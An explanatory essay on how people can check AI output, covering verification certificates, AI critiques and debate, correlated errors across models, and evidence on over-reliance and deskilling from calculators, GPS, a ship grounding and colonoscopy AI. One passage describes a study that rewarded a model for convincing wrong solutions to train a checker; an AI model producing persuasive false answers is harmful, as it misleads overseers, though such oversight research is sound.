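Prime factors show how much a certificate can help. It takes one multiplication to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 8,633. Someone who is given only the number and has to confirm this might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would find the first factor, 89, at the 24th prime. If they are also given the factors, 89 and 97, they need only multiply them and confirm that each is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Whether an answer is harder to check than to produce therefore depends on what the producer provides with it.

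| Task | Is the specification clear? | Certificate or cheap test | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorising 8,633 | Yes | The factors 89 and 97 | The whole answer |
| Multiplying large matrices | Yes | Freivalds' test | The whole answer, with a tiny chance of error |
| Proving a theorem | Only if the formal statement matches the intended claim | A proof in Lean | The proof by machine, the statement by reading it |
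| Counting a city's teachers | Yes, once someone defines "teacher" | The payroll, if it is available | The exact number with the payroll, the rough size without it |
| Writing secure software | Only in part | Tests that find some flaws | That the program works in the cases tested |
| Choosing the best fridge for someone | No | None | Features such as price and size |

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a large website, which takes engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly check that it works. A visitor who makes that check learns nothing about whether the site keeps users' data safe.

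Tasks with a certificate are also less common than the examples make them seem. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a set of open mathematical problems for testing AI, distinguishes problems that ask for an object a computer can check with little computation, such as a graph or a polynomial, from problems that ask for a proof of a general statement. Most are of the second kind and have no such object. Even when there is an object to check, automatic checks can accept wrong solutions and reject right ones, so the benchmark requires proofs in Lean.

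A rough estimate is most useful in the rows of the table where the specification is clear but nobody has supplied a certificate or a better test. The teacher count without the payroll is one example. Much of the ordinary work people give AI systems, such as budgets, forecasts and data summaries, probably belongs there too.

Even an easy check helps only if people use it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested when they do. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Earlier studies had often found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people had reasonably ignored those explanations because using them saved too little work.

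Their results support this. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking an answer much easier than working it out, as they can in a hard maze, where following a proposed route is quicker than finding one. The difficulty of the explanation and the money participants could earn also affected over-reliance. However, a maze has clear rules for what counts as a solution, and following the proposed route is enough to confirm that it works. An AI system's explanation for choosing a particular fridge gives the shopper no comparable way to check the choice.

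### Can another AI system do the checking?

An overseer who doesn't know where to look for errors can ask an AI system to point out possible ones. If the critique is good, the overseer can check one specific claim instead of searching for the error. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that judging whether a suspected bug is real is much easier than finding it in a large program.

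*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them. With that improvement, a reader who would find 40 out of 100 flaws unaided would find 60 and still miss 40. Recchia and colleagues add that summaries are simple compared with work that takes expert knowledge to judge. A reader who confirms every flaw a critique mentions also can't tell from this whether there are others.

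A variation called debate has two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, and early trials, some with lay judges, found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than advice from a single AI. But refuting a false claim can also be hard. If one system asserts that a large number is prime, its opponent may know from a statistical test that the number isn't prime and still be unable to produce a divisor. Leike replies that the opponent could explain the test to the judge, who could accept it as sufficient evidence, but this works only if there is an explanation the judge can follow.

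Researchers have also tried training AI systems to write solutions that are easier to check. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of a model for correct solutions and another for convincing wrong ones, and trained a weaker model to tell them apart. The solutions became easier to follow, but slightly fewer of them were correct.

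Recchia and colleagues also point out that most experiments on oversight record whether the judge rejected a wrong answer, but not whether the judge found the actual mistake. This problem applies to both people and AI systems. An overseer who rejects the figure of 40,000 teachers because the report contains a spelling error has made the right decision, but will accept the next wrong figure if the spelling is correct.

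The overseer could also compare the answer with one that a second AI system produced independently, but shared errors also occur beyond the small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

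Suppose one model gets 50 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. A second model that errs independently on 5% of questions, and picks its wrong answers at random, would repeat about one of those 50 mistakes. If the second model instead fails on half of those 50 questions, and gives the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases, it repeats 15. The overseer then sees two models agree on 15 wrong answers, and may well trust those answers more than if only one model had given them.

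More recent models still make some of the same mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, built on models from different companies, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem concerned a four-dimensional version of a situation that a published paper had analysed in five dimensions. With internet access, the agents running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used that paper's formulas without adapting them. Without web search, those two and an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. These are only examples, and *TheoPhysEval* does not measure how often agents shared an error. They suggest that different models can make the same mistake because they draw on the same source and misapply it in the same way.

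A person's rough estimate from experience can be much less accurate than a second model's and still catch errors that the second model would repeat. This advantage disappears if the person looks up the same paper the AI relied on.

### What is an estimate worth when the AI is better?

The most accurate agent in the physics study, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems with internet access, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A world expert in the right specialty would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more wrong. They looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions and confirmed that Astra's answer was correct in every case.

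These experts had worked out full solutions, which are far more reliable than rough estimates, yet the AI was right in nearly all the disagreements. The disagreements were still worth investigating, as are those between a rough estimate and an AI's answer.

Suppose that out of 1,000 problems the AI gets 20 wrong and an expert gets 60 wrong, and that their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 79 problems. The AI will be right in about 59 of those disagreements and wrong in 20. The expert is usually the one who has made the mistake, but someone who investigates the 79 disagreements will come across all 20 of the AI's errors without having to study the other 921 problems. (The error rates are invented.)

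Comparing answers works only if somebody can find out which one is right. In the physics study, experts could recheck their own solutions to find the faulty step. An overseer with only a rough estimate has fewer steps to recheck, and may have to look for a certificate or a test instead. Comparing answers also can't reveal an error that the AI and the expert share.

A rough estimate would also catch fewer of the AI's errors than a full solution would, especially if better models make subtler errors. Chandra and colleagues describe the mistakes of the second-placed agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as subtle. In one problem, it used starting data from a published paper instead of the data in the question, which would not necessarily make the answer look absurd. Some errors by weaker agents would have been obvious to an expert. These are only a few mistakes in one field, but if the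 pattern holds more widely, the errors that rough estimates catch best will become rarer before the others do.

As AI becomes more capable, an overseer's estimate remains more useful if it draws on information the AI lacks. Suppose an AI calculates the number of teachers in a city from a population of ten million, because a file labelled with the city's name covers the whole region. A more capable AI might do every later step perfectly and still report ten times too many teachers. An official who knows that the city has a million people can catch the mistake, even if the AI is far better at arithmetic.

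## Do people notice when a calculator gives a wrong answer?

Calculators have been faster and more accurate than their users for about fifty years, and several researchers have rigged them to give wrong answers to see whether people notice. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes a 1980 experiment by Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt, who told students and adults who were good estimators to check their estimates on a rigged calculator. The participants usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong.

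They had estimated the answer but did not act on the mismatch. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how far the calculator's answer was from their estimate, which Craghead's short account does not give. Someone who estimates 500 should normally trust a calculator that shows 560, but not one that shows 5,600.

Glasgow and Reys (1998) again used a rigged calculator in *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* to study how far highly numerate people defer to calculators. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) ran three studies with 482 undergraduates, 362 of whom had a rigged calculator.

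### The three studies

The students believed they were trying out a tutoring program. They solved six problems with an on-screen calculator and answered 28 questions that measured their numeracy. In Study 1, half of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of the six problems and rounded the result. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. Some students saw only the numbers, while others saw a concrete version that asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, or how much a student paid per credit hour if 12 hours cost $6,766.

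LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious about a problem if they overrode the calculator by entering the correct answer, or re-checked by typing the calculation at least twice. They also noted who used a feedback box at the end to report a fault. Re-checking produced the same wrong answer, so a student could count as suspicious and still submit it. The share of students who corrected an error was therefore no higher than the share who showed suspicion, and may have been lower. Students with a normal calculator almost never re-checked these two problems.

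In Study 2, all 120 students had a rigged calculator that added 120% to answers instead of 15%. It gave the grandmother's age as 114 and the cost of a credit hour as $1,240. The researchers had tried errors of 30%, 60% and 90% in pilot tests, but only 120% raised suspicion substantially. They also added two problems whose answers broke a basic rule. The calculator gave −9 × −7 the wrong sign, and it added 3 to the answer to 0.5 × 0.9. Study 3 repeated this with 122 students and offered a prize for good performance.

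The table shows, for each problem, how many of the students who used the calculator showed suspicion. The percentages are calculated from the counts because some of the percentages printed for Study 3 do not match the counts.

| Problem | Correct answer | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%), shown 60 | 53 of 87 (61%), shown 114 | 53 of 96 (55%), shown 114 |
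| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%), shown 648 | 16 of 110 (15%), shown 1,240 | 28 of 94 (30%), shown 1,240 |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | Not used | 42 of 72 (58%), shown −63 | 29 of 75 (39%), shown −63 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | Not used | 26 of 99 (26%), shown 3.45 | 36 of 94 (38%), shown 3.45 |

Most students given a rigged calculator did not report a fault. Four of 120 did in Study 1, 47 of 120 in Study 2, and 54 of 122 in Study 3. Nobody asked them directly whether the calculator worked, so some may have noticed without mentioning it. Students who became suspicious still used the calculator on later problems about as often as the others did.

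### Who became suspicious?

Students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to show suspicion in all three studies. Based on the statistical model for Study 1, if one student had a 20% chance of showing suspicion, a student who scored 4.5 points higher (about one standard deviation) would have about a 38% chance. In Study 2, where the relationship was weaker, the chance would rise from 20% to about 30%. But highly numerate students used the calculator about as readily as everyone else, even for 1994 − 1942.

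Concrete wording made no clear difference to suspicion in Study 1 but a large one in Studies 2 and 3. In Study 2, it multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. Across the studies, the larger error did not significantly raise suspicion among students who saw only the numbers. Many of the students who objected to 114 may therefore have done so because they knew a woman born in 1942 could not be 114 in 1994, without estimating the difference between the two years.

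In Study 1, some students had to wait four seconds for each answer, which the researchers hoped would encourage them to estimate it first. The delay had no significant effect, but so few students became suspicious that the study could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with the delay more than doubling the odds of suspicion.

The prize had no clear effect either. Compared with Study 2, suspicion rose on two problems and fell on the other two. But the prize was only a $5 gift card for each of twelve students chosen at random from the top 15%, an average of about 50 cents per participant. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an engineer would behave if a wrong figure could make a bridge collapse.

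The link with numeracy does not prove that teaching people to estimate would help them catch errors. More numerate students may also be more careful, or may have tried harder on the day, and either could explain both their scores and their suspicion. Effort probably affects the scores, since students offered the prize scored about two points higher on the numeracy test than those in the earlier studies, but they were not clearly more suspicious of the calculator. To test whether training works, researchers would have to train some people and not others, then compare how many errors each group catches.

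### Would a quick estimate have exposed the errors?

An overseer whose estimate is typically off by a factor of two will miss most answers that are double the correct value. Estimates can be much more precise when the problem supplies all the numbers. From 1942 to 1992 is 50 years, so the grandmother cannot be much older than 50 in 1994. For the division, 12 × 500 is 6,000 and 12 × 600 is 7,200, so the answer must lie between 500 and 600, which rules out 1,240 and even 648.

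Some of the wrong answers also failed simpler checks. The difference between 1994 and 1942 has to end in 2, because 4 minus 2 is 2, so neither 60 nor 114 can be right. Half of 0.9 has to be less than 0.9, so 3.45 is too large.

The students who missed these errors must therefore have been unable to estimate the answer, not tried to, or trusted the calculator over their own estimate. The suspicion measures cannot separate these explanations, because a student who doubted the 648 but entered it without retyping anything looks the same as one who never thought about it.

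Other research gives some support to each of these explanations. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier work in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it. The good estimators in the 1980 experiment did estimate, but they usually accepted the calculator's answer over their own. Lack of skill probably explains part of the difference between the subtraction and division results. Hanson and Hogan (2000), in *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, gave 77 students only a short time to estimate each answer. The students got most whole-number additions and subtractions right but did poorly on multiplying and dividing decimals. They were better at working out exact answers than at estimating them.

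That last result gives reason to doubt that people will fall back on estimation when they can't do a full calculation. Schools teach fixed procedures for exact answers, and a student can follow one correctly without having much idea how large the result should be.

### Judging whether an answer is reasonable

Research on mathematics teaching has studied this more directly by asking people whether a given answer makes sense. Deslis and Desli (2022), in *Does this Answer Make Sense?*, distinguish two ways to judge an answer. People can ask whether it fits the numbers and operations. For example, 74.8 ÷ 3 cannot be 26.2, because 75 ÷ 3 is only 25. They can also ask whether it fits the real world. If a bus holds 30 people, 105 people need four buses, although the division gives 3.5.

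Deslis and Desli tested how well 80 fifth-graders and 80 adults in Greece could judge whether a result fitted the numbers and whether it fitted the real world. The adults did better overall. The children judged the fit with the numbers better than the fit with the real world, and the adults showed the opposite pattern. The adults' pattern is consistent with the effect of concrete wording on LaCour's students, who were also adults. Both age groups applied rules and standard procedures more often than they thought about what the result meant, but only thinking about the meaning was associated with more correct answers.

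Many of the studies that Deslis and Desli review found low scores. Menon (2004) gave 750 students aged 13 to 17 the product 15.24 × 4.5 as shown on a broken calculator, which displayed the digits 6858 without a decimal point. Only 41% put the point in the right place. Estimating the product as 15 × 4 = 60 is enough to show that the answer is 68.58. The rule taught in school, adding up the decimal places in the two numbers, gives three places and therefore 6.858. This is wrong because the full product is 68.580 and the calculator dropped the final zero.

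This task is closer to catching a misplaced decimal point in an AI system's output than anything LaCour and colleagues tested, because putting the decimal point in the wrong place makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten or more. But Menon's students knew that the decimal point was missing, while an overseer who sees 6.858 in a finished report has no warning that its decimal point might be wrong.

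Judging real-world sizes can be just as hard for children. In a 2017 study by Yang, about a third of 790 Taiwanese fourth-graders found it more reasonable that someone could fit 5,000 textbooks into a school bag, or 5,000 M&Ms into their mouth, than that someone could lift a 5,000-gram pig. That is five kilograms, the weight of a piglet. Some of these children may have known roughly what a pig weighs but been misled by the unit.

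### Do calculators weaken arithmetic?

Most of the classroom evidence suggests that calculators are not to blame for this. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 529 results from 79 research reports on calculators in schools. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons became better at basic pencil-and-paper skills, both in exercises and in solving problems, and had a better attitude to mathematics. The exception was Grade 4, when children are about nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Hembree and Dessart published the analysis of these reports in 1986.

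Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that students' calculation and problem-solving skills improved when they could use calculators in tests. Such tests measure what the student and the calculator can do together, so they are weaker evidence of the student's own skills. Hembree's pencil-and-paper results are more relevant to whether people can notice a calculator's mistakes.

The education magazine Tes reports on a newer review of international research, which it links to the Nuffield Foundation. The review also concludes that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic. It found that pupils who learn to use them together with mental methods tend to use them less often and more sensibly. It still advises against daily use in primary schools, but recommends more frequent, unrestricted access in secondary schools.

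Restricting calculators did not seem to improve students' basic skills either. Jones and Tanner (1998) compared 1,545 students in three groups, based on how much their schools restricted or discouraged calculators. The groups' average basic skills scores were 27.8, 28.4 and 28.0, and the differences were not significant. The schools had chosen their own policies, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

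LaCour and colleagues cite several more recent studies as evidence that calculator use is associated with weaker skills, but at least one of them does not show this. In *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, Boyle and Farreras (2015) randomly gave calculators to about half of 200 college students before a test of elementary arithmetic. With a calculator, 58 of 103 students got everything right, compared with 32 of 97 without one. The experiment shows that calculators help people during a test, but not how years of using them affect a person's own arithmetic.

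When studies find that frequent calculator users have weaker skills, the calculator use could be either the cause or the result, because people who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use one. In LaCour's Study 3, students who took longer on some of the numeracy questions used the calculator more often, but this pattern did not appear in Studies 1 and 2.

This evidence doesn't show what happens to adults who stop doing arithmetic altogether. The students in Hembree's analysis were still taking ordinary mathematics lessons, which gave them practice that most working adults don't get. The reviews also measured how well students could calculate and solve problems, and a student can do both well and still not check a calculator's answer.

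### How far do the results apply to AI?

LaCour and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to spreadsheets, statistical software and decision aids. But people have good reason to trust calculators, which almost always do the calculation entered correctly. Most wrong answers occur because the user presses the wrong key or chooses the wrong calculation.

When a calculator's answer conflicts with mental arithmetic, trusting the calculator is usually sensible for anyone who makes more mistakes in their head than when typing. The easiest way to find out which answer is wrong is to type the calculation again, since few people make the same typing mistake twice.

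A student who checked the rigged calculator by retyping 1994 − 1942 saw the same wrong answer, 60, which would normally be strong evidence that the answer was right. An overseer who asks an AI system the same question again may have a similar problem. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, averaging 30 answers from the same small language model barely reduced its error.

Typing errors can also be much larger than the errors in these studies. Someone who enters 6,766 ÷ 1.2 instead of 6,766 ÷ 12 gets an answer ten times too high. LaCour and colleagues did not test a tenfold error on these problems, so people may well notice their own large typing errors more often than the table suggests.

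Errors are harder to notice when the user chooses the wrong calculation. LaCour's students also had to simplify −5.25², where the usual convention is to square the number first and then apply the minus sign. Only 7 of 120 students in Study 2 and 9 of 122 in Study 3 got it right. Most students multiplied 5.25 by itself, and nearly all of those who did gave a positive answer. The calculator had done the multiplication correctly, so estimating the size of the answer would not have revealed the mistake.

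Boyle and Farreras found a similar limit. None of the students with a calculator got 92 × 34 wrong, compared with 22 of those without one. But the calculator made little difference on a two-step problem that asked how much money two girls had together if one had $2.75 and the other had 95 cents more. 18 of 103 students with a calculator got it wrong, as did 20 of 97 without one.

A calculator user chooses the calculation and can see the numbers they enter. When an AI system is asked the same question in words, it chooses the calculation itself. It may well choose better than these students did, but if it adds $2.75 and $0.95 and reports a total of $3.70, an overseer who sees only the total can't check which calculation it did.

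## Does relying on a machine weaken the skill needed to notice its errors?

The calculator studies don't show what happens when someone hands a task to a machine for years. Suppose an official lets an AI system write a city's staffing plans for two years, then accepts its figure of 40,000 teachers for a million people. The official may never have learned to estimate such a number. They may have lost the ability through lack of practice, which is called skill decay. Or they may still have it but no longer use it because the system is usually right.

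The official's mistake looks the same in each case. If they can estimate a figure of about 4,000 without the AI, they still have the skill. If they can't, only a test taken before the two years could show whether they have lost any skill.

### Satellite navigation

Drivers and walkers have used GPS long enough for researchers to look for lasting effects. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. The table shows how GPS use correlated with three outcomes.

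| Outcome | Typical measure | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | Pointing towards places, drawing a map | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Sense of direction | Questionnaire about one's own ability | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | Finding or retracing a route | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.28 to 0.41 |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.25 means that differences in GPS use are associated with about 6% of the variation in people's ratings of their own sense of direction. Miola and colleagues judged that about 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

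The wayfinding result provides little evidence about what people can do without GPS, because eight of the nine experiments that compared GPS users with other groups measured wayfinding while the GPS was on. People often did better with the device than with a map or a compass.

The studies of GPS and environmental knowledge address two different questions. Six experiments had people explore a new place with or without GPS, then tested what they had learned about it. Two found that the GPS group knew less, two found that it did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. Five other studies correlated how much people used GPS with how well they learned a place, and all five found that heavier users did worse.

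The experiments deal with knowledge that people never acquired. In a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, participants walked six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or after an experimenter had led them along the route once. The GPS group was worse than the led group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. They may have been able to learn a route but had no need to. Similarly, an overseer who reads only an AI system's summary of a budget could fail to learn how large the budget's parts are, and so have less to base an estimate on.

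*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations for such results. Spoken directions may stop drivers from noticing their surroundings, or people may learn less because they divide their attention between the device and the street. Either could also make a wrong turn harder to notice, even for someone with an excellent sense of direction.

Long-term effects are harder to establish. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal on two virtual mazes without GPS, and estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use from self-reports. Drivers with more hours noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew poorer maps of one maze (−0.22). Lifetime use did not correlate significantly with performance on six of the eleven maze measures.

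Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more in map drawing (−0.52) and on one test of spatial memory (−0.68). The confidence interval for the second figure ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or quite weak. The follow-up was not originally planned, and many of the other drivers had moved away or could not be reached.

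### Does GPS cause the decline?

Heavy GPS users might navigate worse because they have stopped practising, but people who navigate badly also have more reason to use GPS. Topete and colleagues point out that both can be true, since a poor navigator may rely on the device, get less practice and then rely on it more.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use is probably a cause of poorer spatial memory. They reason that if people used GPS to make up for poor ability, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction as poor. In their sample, lifetime hours of GPS use and self-rated sense of direction were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

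This argument depends on people knowing how good their spatial memory is. In the same study, self-ratings were not significantly related to any measure from one of the two mazes, and people who rated themselves highly did worse on part of the other. A driver with a poor spatial memory might therefore use GPS a lot, for convenience or because they kept getting lost, and still report a good sense of direction. The retest doesn't rule this out either. The confidence interval for the correlation between GPS hours and changes in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which covers nearly every possible value. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group.

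In *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues found that long-term GPS users were worse at mentally rotating objects, which statistically accounted for their poorer learning of a virtual environment. They controlled for existing navigation ability, but people who find mental rotation hard may still turn to GPS for that reason. Another study found no link between GPS use and skill at finding the way in new places with a map, according to Yavuz, one of its researchers, who is quoted in PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*.

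Laboratory experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides who uses GPS. But they usually last for a single session. That is long enough to show that someone following GPS directions has learned less about a route, but too short to show that they have become worse at learning routes. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to assign people to use GPS or do without it for months or years, and test their ability to learn routes before and after.

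The amount of use may also be the wrong measure. The 249 participants in Topete and colleagues' two studies said they used GPS most often to estimate travel time and traffic, which even an excellent navigator can't know from memory. They reported using it less in familiar places. A poorer sense of direction was associated specifically with using turn-by-turn directions. Hours spent with an AI system may be similarly uninformative, since a person can ask it for data they lack or for a judgement they could have made themselves.

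The three outcomes in the meta-analysis don't include whether people notice when the device is wrong. Someone who can't draw a map of the city might still notice from the position of the sun that the car is heading the wrong way. To measure whether people notice such errors, researchers would have to give some participants a faulty route, as LaCour and colleagues gave students a faulty calculator.

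### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to a loose cable in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

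The cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known one, using the ship's speed and compass heading. It doesn't account for wind or current. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and none of the officers noticed when it chirped for one second and displayed "DR" in small letters. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to detect the change, so it steered by the wrong positions. For about 34 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship off course by an average of half a mile an hour.

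The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it by hand on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched it. They also relied on an alarm that compared the receiver's position with one calculated by the autopilot. After the cable failed, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so the alarm did not sound.

A rough estimate would probably have missed the error too. An officer who multiplied the ship's speed by the time since Bermuda would have repeated the receiver's own calculation. A 17-mile error is also small on a passage of more than 500 miles.

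The ship also had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which gave the right position when the ship ran aground. The NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. But the ship was many miles off course by then, and investigators concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks.

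Shortly before 7 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he thought the GPS made that unnecessary. During the next watch, lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The new officer on watch acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When a lookout then reported blue and white water straight ahead, he again did nothing.

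Lack of basic navigation skill is an unlikely explanation. The captain had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer since 1971, and neither had previously served on a ship with such an automated bridge. The officers testified that they knew what "DR" meant. They only needed to check the other receiver or look up the lights on a chart to recognise that they were in the wrong place. They may have stopped making such checks because, as the NTSB suggested, three and a half years of reliable GPS had persuaded them that a second source was unnecessary.

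The NTSB blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment as well as over-reliance, and found that most of the officers did not fully understand how the automated system worked. Nobody tested whether their traditional skills had faded. A single accident also can't show how often crews catch such errors, because there is usually no official investigation when a crew notices a loose cable in time.

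### Endoscopists who work without AI again

Medicine provides the most direct test so far of what happens to experienced professionals after they start using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for growths in the bowel, and AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

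*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

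The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial difference.

The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and both age and sex affect how likely a patient is to have an adenoma. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences. They could not adjust for everything, though, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal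 variation, other trends over time and differences between patients as possible explanations. It found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

If AI did cause the fall, skill decay seems an unlikely mechanism. Three months is short compared with 28 years, and the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the later period without AI. They may instead have become used to waiting for a marker to appear and looked less carefully when there was none. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

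*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after AI is taken away. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies in three series, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

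| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who did the most examinations in the last series already had the highest rates in the first. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any point. Between the first and last series, three of them improved and three got worse.

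This doesn't contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the marker could fade once the marker is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a handful of examinations in the last series. They were also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a harmful effect of AI, and there was no comparable group that trained without AI over the same period.

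Two other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues, as described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better performance in later colonoscopies. It included only six doctors, however, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

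These studies are closer to oversight than the navigation research is, because a doctor needs the same ability to find a growth that the AI has missed. But none of the results shows how often doctors found such growths while the AI was running. A doctor who searches less carefully would presumably find fewer, even with no loss of skill.

### Learning with an AI assistant

In experiments with learners, researchers can randomly assign who gets AI, which makes it much easier to establish cause. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey mathematics practice with or without an AI assistant. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it.

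A third group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of simply giving the answer. Their practice scores were 127% higher, and their exam results were about the same as those of students without AI. The harm therefore depended on how the assistant worked. Most of the students with the ordinary chatbot were probably not losing a skill, since they were still supposed to be learning the material.

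*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

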